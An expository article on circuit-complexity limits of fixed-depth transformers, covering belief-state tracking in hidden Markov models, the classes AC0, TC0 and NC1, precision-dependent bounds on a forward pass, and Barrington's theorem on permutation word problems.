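# Circuit-complexity limits on what fixed-depth transformers can represent exactly

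## What does an ideal next-token predictor keep track of, and how is a transformer's computation measured?

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. A language model takes text, cut into units called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, so one run of it resembles a logic circuit of fixed depth. Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, sorts problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them, and mathematicians have studied the limits of fixed-depth circuits since the early 1980s. Those limits matter for prediction whenever the best guess about the next token depends on something that changes as the text goes along, such as the position of the pieces in a chess game recorded as a list of moves.

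### Hidden states and beliefs about them

Defining the best guess exactly requires a source of text whose workings are simple and fully specified. The usual choice is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits one visible token at each step. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, specify an HMM by its starting state, the probabilities of moving between states, and the probability of each token in each state. Real language is far messier, but for an HMM we can write down the ideal predictor, which outputs the true conditional distribution of the next token given all previous tokens.

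The ideal predictor has no access to the hidden state itself. It works from the belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given all tokens seen so far. When a new token arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

new belief in s = P(token | s) × Σ P(s | s′) × (old belief in s′), divided by the total over all s

The sum runs over every state s′ the process might have been in one step earlier, and it accounts for the move from s′ to the current state. The factor in front of the sum accounts for the evidence in the token.

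Suppose a process has two states, A and B. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It emits the token "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits "0". Before any token arrives, each state has probability 0.5. If the first token is "1", state A gets the weight 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and state B gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing both weights by their sum, 0.55, gives the belief (0.727, 0.273).

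To predict the next token, we first account for a possible change of state, which makes the probability of A 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The probability of another "1" is then 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641. A second "1" would raise the probability of A to 0.851, and a "0" would lower it to 0.380.

The same two numbers are enough to predict the future as well as the entire past does, whether that past is ten tokens long or ten thousand. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state, for any source of tokens, as a function of the past that gives exactly the same expectations about the future as the full past does. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

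A belief state usually holds more than the next-token probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that each belief determines one next-token distribution, but the distribution does not generally determine the belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a small process that shows the difference. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. If an observer who does not know where in the cycle the process started sees "01", the next token must be the random bit. If the observer sees "10" instead, the 0 was either the random bit, in which case a 0 comes next, or the fixed 0, in which case a 1 comes next. These are equally likely, so the next-token probabilities are the same as after "01". But the token after next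 is certainly a 0 after "01" and has only a one in four chance of being a 0 after "10", so a predictor that kept only its current next-token probabilities could not predict it correctly in both cases.

Shai and colleagues also distinguish two tasks in prediction: learning how the process works and inferring its current state from the tokens so far. The circuit limits concern the second task, which even someone with the full specification of the process must still do.

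The belief update has a convenient form if the process emits each token while moving between states, the convention Shai and colleagues use. Each token then has its own matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting that token and moving from state i to state j. In the example above, the matrix for "1" has the rows (0.72, 0.03) and (0.08, 0.27). Tracking the belief then means computing one long ordered product, in which the starting belief is multiplied by each token's matrix in turn, and rescaling the result so that its entries sum to one.

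Some processes leave no room for doubt about the state. Put a ball under one of three cups, and let every token name two cups that trade places. If the ball starts under cup 1, then "swap 1 and 3" followed by "swap 2 and 3" brings it to position 2. In the reverse order the same two swaps bring it to position 3. The belief here is a single known state: a list with a 1 at the ball's position and 0 everywhere else, and each token merely moves the 1. (If the text never lifts a cup, of course, the ball's position is of no use for predicting the swaps. The state matters to a predictor only so far as later tokens depend on it.)

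In the two-state example, the influence of an early token also fades, because the state has since had many chances to switch. It doesn't fade with the cups, where overlooking one swap a thousand steps back can put the ball in the wrong place now. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, call problems of this kind state tracking, in which a text gives a sequence of updates and the task is to give the final state. Their example has five balls, and they count following the pieces in a chess game and evaluating computer code among the cases with the same structure.

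### One forward pass of a transformer

The obvious way to keep a belief up to date is to revise it at each token. A recurrent neural network, an older design, does this by computing its internal state at each token from its state at the previous token, so a text of n tokens takes n sequential steps.

A transformer processes all positions in parallel. One forward pass runs the input through the transformer's layers once and produces one next-token distribution. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the parts of a forward pass in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a code for the token's position. Each layer then does two things to these vectors.

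- Attention moves information between positions. At every position the model computes a score for that position and for each earlier one, by comparing a vector derived from here (the query) with a vector derived from there (the key). It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors (the values).
- A feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same parameters everywhere.

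In each layer, the attention and feedforward sublayers both add their results to the vector already at each token's position. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

A longer input adds positions but not layers. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models that Balcells and colleagues tested, has a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position and accepts up to 262,144 tokens. It uses the same 32 layers whether the input has ten tokens or 262,144.

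This is a constraint because of how positions are connected. At position 500, attention in a given layer draws on the vectors that the layer below produced at positions 1 to 500. It can't use what the same layer computes at position 499. So if the model completes its belief about the first 499 tokens only in the top layer, that belief comes too late to be used at position 500 in the same pass. The model has to assemble the belief for position 500 from less finished results in lower layers. In a pass with L layers, information travels at most L steps (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*). A longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. The model gets more serial steps only by emitting a token and taking it back in as input.

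### Circuits, size and depth

Counting layers gives only a rough measure of a transformer's computation, since one layer can do more computation than another. Boolean circuits provide a common unit. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Complexity Theory*, describe a circuit as a diagram that shows how to derive an output from an input by combining AND, OR and NOT operations. Each operation is a gate, and wires carry bits from gate to gate without looping back.

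A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way from the input bits to the result. If every gate acts as soon as its inputs are ready, depth measures the parallel running time and size measures the total work.

A circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so a problem defined for inputs of every length needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each length n. Text can be converted to bits by giving each token a fixed-length code. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys the classes of circuit families that matter for transformers. Most of the argument about fixed depth uses three of these classes.

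**AC0** consists of the functions computed by polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. For example, the function that checks whether a string of n bits contains a "1" is in AC0, because a single OR gate connected to all n bits computes this at depth one for every n.

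Circuits of this kind cannot count well enough to determine whether more than half of the bits are 1, or whether the number of 1s is odd, a task called parity. Furst, Saxe and Sipser published a proof of these limits in 1984, and it does not depend on any conjecture.

**TC0** is the same class with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1. Fixing some of its inputs to constants turns it into a threshold gate, which outputs 1 when at least k of the n bits are 1, for any chosen k. Threshold gates let a circuit count the 1s and so compute parity. The circuit has one threshold gate for each k from 1 to n, all in parallel. The number of 1s is exactly k when the gate for k outputs 1 and the gate for k + 1 outputs 0. An AND gate with a NOT checks this for each odd k, and a final OR gate combines the results. The circuit uses about 2n gates and has four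 levels however long the string is.

TC0 also contains sorting and the multiplication and division of whole numbers, as Strobl and colleagues note. One forward pass of a transformer falls within TC0 under standard assumptions about numerical precision, and this bound still allows a wide range of computations.

**NC1** consists of the functions computed by polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows as log n. The standard example is multiplying permutations in a tree. If a text lists eight shuffles (any rearrangements) of five cups, a circuit can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, in parallel. Each pair becomes one shuffle with the same effect as the two in sequence. Four shuffles remain after the first round, two after the second, and one after the third. The tree gives the right answer because grouping the shuffles differently doesn't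 change the result, as long as they stay in order.

The tree takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and twenty for a million. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so there are only 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles, and combining any pair takes a small, fixed amount of computation. The total depth therefore grows in proportion to log n. Algebraists call this task the word problem of a group. The same tree works for the belief matrices above because matrix multiplication is also associative, though exact arithmetic on the entries is a separate problem.

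The tree's depth grows logarithmically with input length, so any fixed number of levels is too few for a circuit that follows the tree on long enough inputs. This does not prove that the problem needs the extra depth, because another circuit with majority gates might multiply permutations without a tree, just as threshold gates compute parity without going through the bits one by one.

Nobody has ruled this out. The classes are ordered as follows, with two larger ones, L and P, at the end. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n, and P contains those it can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n.

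AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

Each class contains the ones to its left. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because majority is in TC0 and provably not in AC0. For the other steps, no one has proved whether the containment is strict, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 equals P remains open.

Merrill and colleagues call it a widely held conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, and they add that no problem in P is known unconditionally to lie outside TC0. The claim that a transformer cannot multiply permutations in one pass therefore means that it cannot do so for all input lengths unless TC0 equals NC1. Few specialists expect the two classes to be equal, but the claim still depends on assuming that they differ. The result that parity lies outside AC0 needs no such assumption.

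### Why the size limit and the unbounded length matter

For any fixed input length n, a circuit of depth three can compute any function of n bits, including each bit of the product of a list of permutations. The circuit is a lookup table with one AND gate for each string whose correct answer is 1. NOT gates are placed where the string has zeros, so that its AND gate outputs 1 on exactly that string. A single OR gate takes the outputs of all the AND gates.

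Such a circuit can be very large, because there are 2ⁿ strings. Katz (2015), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, gives n·2ⁿ as a sufficient size for every function of n bits. With no limit on depth, a better design needs only about 2ⁿ/n gates. This is essentially optimal, because most functions require about that many. Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, credit this lower bound to Claude Shannon in 1949 and the matching construction to Oleg Lupanov in 1965.

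The table quickly becomes impractically large. There are 120¹⁰⁰ (about 10²⁰⁸) possible lists of 100 shuffles of five cups, and a table needs an entry for each. The tree handles any one of these lists with 99 pairwise combinations.

A limit to polynomial size excludes the table. But this limit rules something out only if n can grow without bound, because at any single length every number of gates is below some polynomial. Strobl and colleagues make the same point about formal languages, which are sets of strings. If the strings have a maximum length, every language is finite and many of the distinctions between classes disappear. This is why the theorems cover every input length.

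The theorems usually also require uniformity, which closes a similar loophole. A circuit family can have a different circuit for each input length, so someone could store answers in the choice of circuits. For example, if each circuit outputs a constant, 1 for some lengths and 0 for others, the family can "solve" a problem that depends only on length, even one that no computer program can solve. In a uniform family, a simple procedure takes n and describes the circuit for length n. Uniform families are the natural comparison for a transformer because its trained parameters stay the same whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

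Real models have a maximum context length, but Strobl and colleagues argue that theory can still treat length as unbounded because the maximum keeps growing. Their example in 2023 was a model with room for 128,000 tokens, about half of what Qwen3.5-9B has. That is a good reason for the assumption, but a theorem about all lengths does not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail. A model with many layers and short inputs may never reach that length.

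Exact tracking means computing the correct current state, or the belief state within a fixed small tolerance, on every input of every length. For an input of n tokens, updating a belief one token at a time achieves this in n sequential steps, and combining shuffles in a tree achieves it in about log n rounds. A transformer has the same L layers for every input, which raises the question of whether a fixed number of layers can compute the ideal predictor's state exactly.

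## Why is a fixed-depth transformer confined to TC0?

The proof that one forward pass stays inside TC0 replaces each operation in the transformer with a circuit that computes the same result. If all these circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, so does the whole pass, because the number of layers is constant. Early proofs of this kind covered simplified forms of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, extended the method to any rule for computing attention scores, including the one language models use.

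### The circuit, layer by layer

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the vector at each position, and every intermediate result, fits into c·log₂ n bits for some constant c. This is enough to write down a position. For example, 18 bits can number all 262,144 positions that Qwen3.5-9B accepts. But one vector can't hold a long text without loss, so the model has to spread its work across positions.

Every function of a few short numbers can be computed by a lookup table. If the input has c·log n bits, the table needs at most 2^(c·log n) = nᶜ rows, so a circuit of depth three and polynomial size can implement it. For example, the product of two 16-bit numbers has 32 input bits, so its table has 2³² rows, about 4.3 billion. When n = 65,536, log n is 16 and the table has n² rows. This is an impractical way to build a multiplier, but the proof only requires polynomial size.

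The attention in these models turns scores into weights with the softmax rule, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The circuit for one layer then has five stages:

1. For every pair of positions, a table takes the two vectors and outputs the exponential of their score. The dot product of query and key happens inside this table. The depth is 3.
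2. For every position, a circuit adds up these exponentials over all the positions that it attends to. Call the depth of this adding circuit D.
3. For every pair, a table divides the exponential by the total and multiplies the attended position's vector by the result. The depth is 3.
4. For every position, a circuit adds up the weighted vectors. The depth is D again.
5. For every position, a table computes the feedforward network, together with the additions to the residual stream and any rescaling of the vector. The depth is 3.

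Each layer contributes 9 + 2D levels, and a table at the bottom that combines each token with its position code contributes 3. A transformer with L layers therefore has a circuit of depth 3 + L × (9 + 2D), which is 291 + 64D for 32 layers. The input length n does not appear in the formula because a longer input requires more and larger tables but no extra levels. One more table at the top can turn the final vector into next-token probabilities.

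Only stages 2 and 4 need majority gates, because they add n numbers, which together have too many bits for a table. If the numbers are written in binary, one below the other, threshold gates can count the 1s in each column, as they did for parity, and a standard construction combines the column counts in a constant number of further levels. Floating-point numbers have different scales, so the circuit first shifts them all to a common scale, which turns them into whole numbers with polynomially many bits. It then adds these exactly and keeps the leading bits of the sum.

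Any circuit class that contains these transformers must also contain the majority function, because they can compute it. If the input is a string of n bits and a position gives each bit the same weight, 1/n, the weighted sum is the fraction of 1s. The feedforward network can then check whether this fraction is at least one half, which is the majority function. Majority is provably outside AC0, so AC0 cannot contain these transformers.

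Merrill and Sabharwal connect the bound to the parallelism behind the transformer's success. Running operations in parallel makes training on a huge scale practical, but a highly parallel computation is also a shallow one. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. Their theorem covers only a single pass, so it does not apply to a model that reads its own output back in.

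### Uniform circuits

The construction so far shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each length, which is a non-uniform bound. Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem is stronger because it shows that a program can print the circuit for length n using memory proportional to log n. Complexity theorists call such a family L-uniform.

The program needs so little memory because the circuit is very repetitive. It loops over layers, positions and table rows, and stores little more than the loop counters. It fills in each row by computing the operation that the table represents, which fits in the same amount of memory because the numbers are short. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) proved a uniform bound for average-hard attention, which splits the weight equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores all others.

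*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, tightens the condition to DLOGTIME uniformity. This requires a machine to answer questions such as "what type of gate is number k?" and "does gate j feed gate k?" in time proportional to log n, which is about the time it takes to read the numbers j and k. Strobl and colleagues point out an immediate consequence of this bound, which is that every language such a transformer recognises can be defined by a first-order formula with majority quantifiers ("for most positions i, ...").

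The stricter condition also leads to a result that doesn't depend on a conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs, lies outside DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. Together with the tighter bound, this means that no transformer with logarithmic precision can compute permanents of every size in one pass. The result doesn't establish a similar limit on tracking hidden states. The permanent is a much harder problem than following shuffled cups, for which a tree of logarithmic depth is enough, and Allender's proof doesn't apply to problems that easy.

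### How many bits per number?

Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, whatever the length of the input. This is more restrictive than logarithmic precision and lowers the upper bound on what they can compute. In 2023 Chiang, Cholak and Pillay placed fixed-precision transformers with sinusoidal position codes inside a counting logic strictly weaker than uniform TC0, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) recounts. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues then proved an upper bound of AC0, which excludes counting.

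Their proof depends on how computers round sums. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit finds the exact sum of n numbers and rounds once at the end. Li and colleagues round after every addition, as hardware does, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits. If it starts at 10 and adds 0.4 twice, it ends at 10, because 10.4 rounds to 10 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 10.8, which rounds to 11.

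With constant precision, the running total can take only a fixed number of values, so a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, can add n numbers. Its state is the running total, which each new term updates. An automaton with only two states can compute parity by switching state at every 1. Rounded addition can't do this because it preserves order. If x is at least as large as y, then for any term t, x + t is still at least as large as y + t after rounding.

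Suppose adding a block of terms raises the total from x to x′. Adding the same block again starts from x′, so the result is at least x′. However often the block repeats, the total never returns to x, but rises until it stops changing. If the first block lowers the total, the same argument shows that it falls until it stops changing. Automata that never cycle under a repeated input are called counter-free, and everything they compute is in AC0 by a classical theorem. The sum was the only stage of the layer that needed majority gates, so the whole transformer is now in AC0.

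A transformer whose number of layers and bits of precision stay fixed as the input grows therefore cannot compute parity at every input length, even with a separate set of parameters for each length. Parity is provably outside AC0, so this result does not depend on TC0 and NC1 being different. The limit also applies to tracking a simple hidden state. If a ball starts under a known one of two cups, and each token either swaps the cups or leaves them alone, the ball's final position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd. A constant-precision transformer therefore cannot track the ball exactly at every input length.

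The length at which precision runs out depends on the number format. Half-precision (16-bit) numbers have 11 significant bits, so a running total of 1s stalls at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. With 32-bit numbers, which have 24 significant bits, the total stalls at 16,777,216, which is 64 times the context length of Qwen3.5-9B. A model that adds in 32 bits can therefore count exactly at any length it accepts, although it may lose digits when it stores the result in fewer bits. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same general point, that a large constant leaves room for hard problems at small n. So logarithmic precision is often the better idealisation at present context lengths, and the AC0 bound describes behaviour at far greater lengths.

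The proof for constant precision does not extend to logarithmic precision, because the depth of an automaton's circuit depends on its number of states, and the running total has more possible values as n grows. Li and colleagues use a different argument for this case, which gives TC0 when the numbers are fixed-point, meaning that the binary point stays in one place. They leave open whether the bound also holds for floating-point numbers, which have an exponent, with rounding after every addition.

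Using more than log n bits per number does not necessarily take a transformer out of TC0. In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Chiang (2024) proved the same DLOGTIME-uniform bound for softmax attention with polynomially many bits per number, and for average-hard attention with no rounding at all. With n² bits per number, for instance, a 1,000-token input would have a million bits in every entry of every vector. Lookup tables are useless for numbers this long, but TC0 circuits can multiply and divide n-bit numbers and add n of them, so longer numbers alone do not take the arithmetic out of TC0.

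### An exact description of one fixed-precision model

For transformers with constant precision, AC0 is only an upper bound. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies the exact class of languages that one such transformer recognises, and this class is much smaller than AC0. The model has softmax attention and no positional encodings, and each position attends only to strictly earlier ones.

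This model recognises exactly the languages that a simple temporal logic can define. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes the logic. Its formulas are built from tests for which token is at the current position, using "not", "and" and one operator P, which means "at some strictly earlier position". For example, P(b and P(a)) is true if a b occurs earlier, with an a somewhere before it. To classify a text, we evaluate the formula at the position just after the text ends.

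This logic cannot express whether the last token was an a. As the text grows, a statement of the form P(...) can change from false to true but never back. A formula contains a fixed number of these statements, so its truth value can change only a fixed number of times, however long the text gets. But on the text "abababab...", the correct answer changes with every token. The same argument rules out parity, because the parity of a string of 1s changes with every token.

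An AC0 circuit can easily read off the last token, but the logic cannot, so the logic is strictly narrower than AC0. The result shows how much a practical model depends on its positional encodings. Without them, fixed-precision attention can detect that something occurred earlier, but it cannot reliably pick out the previous token.

### Wider vectors and padding tokens

If precision and depth are fixed, a designer can still add parallel computation by giving each vector more entries or by appending tokens with no content, but neither lifts the bound. Appending nᵏ padding tokens to an input of n tokens means the circuit has to simulate n + nᵏ positions, so its size becomes a larger polynomial in n, but its depth stays the same. If a vector has polynomially many entries, its dot products become long sums, which TC0 circuits can compute. The theorems of Li and colleagues already allow polynomial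 width for both the AC0 and TC0 bounds.

Extra tokens do help a transformer compute more of the functions that the bound allows. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, studied filler such as "..." placed after the input. They proved that transformers whose width grows as log n, when given polynomially many of these pause tokens, compute exactly the functions in AC0 at constant precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision.

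The construction represents each gate and each wire of the circuit with one pause token, whose positional encoding specifies how the gates and wires connect. Two transformer layers then compute one level of the circuit. In the first layer, attention copies the value of each earlier gate onto its outgoing wires. In the second, each gate's token sums the values on its incoming wires, and the feedforward network compares the sum with the gate's threshold.

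Without pause tokens, the constant-precision model is strictly weaker than with them, at least if each input length may have its own parameters. The computation over n positions corresponds to a circuit with at most nᵏ gates, where k is fixed for the whole class of models, but for every k, AC0 contains functions that need more than nᵏ gates. For families whose parameters are generated by a simple program, London and Kanade could prove a separation only for a fixed number of layers, and only with more than polynomially many pause tokens. They have no separation at logarithmic precision, because too little is known about how large threshold circuits must be.

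London and Kanade also trained small models on parity, a task within TC0, to see whether filler helps in practice. The models had two layers and four attention heads, and the inputs had between 20 and 300 bits. With ordinary masking, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. A model without masking stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and a masked model with n pause tokens did better still. But all of these models were trained with extra labels for intermediate results. For the pause tokens, the labels stated whether the input contained at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to n ones. When the models were trained on the final answer alone, none beat chance at any length. The fact that a transformer can express a solution with filler is therefore poor evidence that training will find it.

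Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, asked which design choices matter once a transformer has polynomial padding. At constant depth the answer is only whether precision grows with n. They define a transformer's volume as its width times its precision, which is the number of bits at each position. It has to grow at least as fast as log n, since otherwise the model can't give each position its own code. Beyond that:

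- With constant precision, the transformers compute exactly AC0. Increasing the width from logarithmic to polynomial adds nothing.
- With logarithmic precision, they compute exactly TC0, even if the width is constant. Polynomial width adds nothing, and neither does polynomial precision.

So width cannot replace precision. A vector with log n entries of 8 bits each and a vector with 8 entries of log n bits each have the same volume, but with enough padding the first kind of model reaches only AC0 and the second reaches TC0. In the first, every sum over positions saturates after a fixed number of terms, and having more of these sums side by side doesn't restore the count. The requirement applies to the numbers that the model computes as it runs. The stored parameters can have constant precision, so compressing the parameters alone does not push a model down to AC0. (Svete and colleagues also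 show that padded transformers move beyond these two classes when the number of times they repeat their layers grows with the input.)

### Which assumptions matter

The theorems describe idealised transformers, and a few of the idealisations change the result.

The type of attention affects the bound in one case, when each position attends to a single other position. There is then no average to compute, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list an AC0 bound that holds even with arbitrary rational numbers. Practical models combine many positions. Softmax attention and average-hard attention both do this, and they have the same upper bounds of AC0 at constant precision and TC0 at logarithmic precision. With polynomial padding, Svete and colleagues find the two equally powerful.

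Rounding matters most at constant precision, because the parity result depends on what happens when a sum becomes too large. Li and colleagues, like London and Kanade, assume that the sum saturates, meaning it stays at the largest number the format can hold. Some integer arithmetic wraps around instead, so adding one to the maximum gives the minimum. London and Kanade note that their AC0 bound then fails. A sum that wraps around can count modulo a fixed number, and with a single bit, where 1 + 1 = 0, it computes parity. The transformer then belongs to ACC0, a larger class whose circuits can count in this way. London and Kanade regard saturation as a reasonable approximation to the arithmetic of quantised networks, which use numbers with few bits and often clip extreme values.

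Without position codes, a fixed-precision model can do less, as Li and Cotterell's logic shows. Arbitrary codes can add too much power, because they could contain answers that depend on the input length. The depth bounds still hold in that case, but the circuits are no longer uniform. Even codes that a simple program generates can supply information the model could not compute itself. Svete and colleagues give the example of quotients and remainders of position numbers, which a constant-precision transformer cannot compute.

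At logarithmic precision, the exact form of the feedforward network and the rescaling of vectors don't affect the upper bound, because the tables in stage 5 can hold any function that a program can compute from the vector in a small amount of memory. Masking doesn't affect the bound either, since it only removes terms from the sums.

Most of these bounds are only upper bounds, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* emphasises for TC0. The TC0 bound means that no fixed-depth transformer can solve a problem outside TC0 at every input length in a single pass, but it does not guarantee that a given transformer can solve a problem inside TC0. An ordinary transformer, without polynomial padding or polynomial width, may be much weaker than TC0. Svete and colleagues conjecture that it is, unless all of TC0 needs only circuits of some fixed polynomial size. Merrill and Sabharwal show, however,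 that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the input includes a description of that circuit.

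## Which hidden states can such a transformer not track exactly?

The TC0 bound limits a predictor only if some process has a hidden state that no TC0 circuit can compute from the text. The best candidates are processes in which every token changes the state in a fixed, known way, as when the cups trade places. The only difficulty in tracking such a state is applying a long list of updates in the right order.

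### State tracking as a word problem

In such a process, each token stands for a function from states to states. "Swap 1 and 3" sends position 1 to 3, sends 3 to 1, and leaves every other position unchanged. The final state comes from composing all the functions in the text and applying the result to the starting state. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a system like this a semiautomaton, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and token.

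If every token can be undone, as swaps can, the functions form a group. Tracking the state then means solving the group's word problem, which for two cups is parity. For five cups, the group is S5, which contains all 120 permutations of five objects. The 60 permutations that take an even number of swaps form a subgroup called A5.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines the word problem as the yes-or-no question of whether the product is the identity, the permutation that leaves everything in place. This version is just as hard for circuits as computing the product. A circuit can check whether a list of permutations multiplies to g by appending the inverse of g and testing for the identity, and it can run this test for all 120 permutations in parallel.

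The word problem of every finite group is in NC1, because the tree of pairwise combinations solves it. For transformers, the relevant question is which of these problems are also in TC0.

### How shuffled cups can evaluate a formula

The answer for S5, the group of permutations of five objects, comes from a theorem that David Barrington announced in 1986 and published in full in 1989. He proved that composing a sequence of these permutations can evaluate any logical formula of logarithmic depth.

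The construction represents true and false by the combined effect of a list of shuffles. A list encodes a statement with the permutation g if its combined effect is g when the statement is true and no change when the statement is false. One instruction can encode a single input bit by performing g if the bit is 1 and doing nothing otherwise.

Suppose we can encode statement A with g or its inverse g⁻¹, and statement B with h or h⁻¹. To encode "A and B", we join the lists that encode A with g, B with h, A with g⁻¹, and B with h⁻¹, in that order.

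- If both statements are false, nothing moves.
- If only A is true, the cups undergo g and then g⁻¹, which cancel.
- If only B is true, h and h⁻¹ cancel in the same way.
- If both are true, the cups undergo g h g⁻¹ h⁻¹, which mathematicians call the commutator of g and h.

The commutator of g and h is the identity if their order makes no difference, and otherwise it moves at least one element, so the joined list works as an AND gate.

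The rotation g moves the cup at position 1 to position 2, the one at 2 to 3, and the one at 3 to 1. The rotation h does the same with positions 3, 4 and 5. Their commutator applies g, h, g⁻¹ and h⁻¹ in that order. A cup that starts at position 2 moves to 3 under g and to 4 under h, stays at 4 under g⁻¹, and moves back to 3 under h⁻¹. Tracing the other cups in the same way shows that the commutator moves 2 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 2, and leaves 1 and 4 in place.

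The result is again a rotation of three cups, so it can be the input to another AND gate. With five cups, any rotation of three can be the output of such a gate, because the other two supply the positions that g and h need. *Word problems and embedding-obstructions in cellular automata groups on groups* (2025) describes rotations of three as a common way to prove the theorem. It also gives the more general fact that every permutation in A5 is the commutator of two others in A5, which would also be enough for the proof.

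To encode "not A" with g, we encode A with g⁻¹ and then perform g. If A is true the two cancel, and if A is false only g remains. We merge the extra g into the last instruction, so a NOT gate doesn't make the list longer. We can build an OR gate from AND and NOT, since "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)".

Each AND or OR gate joins four lists from the level below, so a formula of depth d becomes a list of at most 4^d shuffles. For example, a formula that checks whether 1,024 bits are all 1 has depth 10 and needs 4¹⁰ shuffles, about a million. A formula in NC1 has depth c·log₂ n for some constant c, so its list has length at most 4^(c·log₂ n) = n^(2c), which is polynomial in n. *Groups with ALOGTIME-hard word problems and PSPACE-complete compressed word problems* (2019) extends the construction to a wider family of groups and also treats the uniform case, in which a simple program must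 generate the lists.

Barrington's construction can decide whether most of n bits are 1 while storing only the arrangement of five cups, as long as the list of instructions can use each bit many times. The theorem surprised specialists because the task seems to require enough memory to count up to n.

It also shows that the word problem of A5 is at least as hard as every other problem in NC1. Each shuffle in the list depends on a single input bit, so a constant-depth circuit can write out the whole list. If a TC0 circuit could then compute the product of the shuffles, the two circuits together would evaluate the original formula in TC0. The same would hold for every problem in NC1, so TC0 would equal NC1.

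A problem in NC1 is NC1-complete if AC0 circuits can translate every NC1 problem into it. The proof uses only rotations of three cups, which are even permutations and so belong to A5. The word problems of both A5 and S5 are therefore NC1-complete. *The Transformation Logics* (2023) gives the general theorem that the word problem of every fixed non-solvable group is NC1-complete.

A transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision cannot correctly multiply a sequence of permutations of five objects in one forward pass at every input length, unless TC0 equals NC1. Liu and colleagues prove the same limit, under the same condition, for every semiautomaton whose updates contain a non-solvable group.

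The hidden state can be very small. In the example above, a true formula moves the ball under cup 2 to position 3, and a false formula leaves it at position 2. Tracking one ball, which has only five possible positions, is therefore already NC1-complete.

Two different tokens are enough as well. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024), which studies decision problems where an agent sees only part of the state, gives an NC1-complete language over the alphabet 0 and 1. In terms of cups, token 0 moves each of the five cups one place along, with the last going to the first position. Token 1 does the same with the first four cups and leaves the fifth alone. The string 0111 swaps the fourth and fifth cups and returns the others to their original places. Combinations of this swap and token 0 can produce all 120 arrangements.

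These limits concern correctness on every input. He and colleagues point out that a shallow circuit that cannot solve a task on every input may still solve it on nearly all of them, so accuracy on random shuffles needs a separate analysis.

### Updates that need only counting

The commutator trick fails in a commutative group because the commutator of any two elements is the identity. A shallow circuit can solve the word problem for such a group because order makes no difference, so the number of times each token occurs determines the product.

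Liu and colleagues show how a transformer can do this for parity with a single layer. Attention adds up the 1s seen so far, and the feedforward network takes the remainder after division by 2. On the string 10110, the running counts are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, and the remainders are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. A process with 60 states arranged in a circle, like the minutes on a clock, works the same way with remainders after division by 60. The sums need logarithmic precision, since a transformer with constant precision cannot compute parity at every length.

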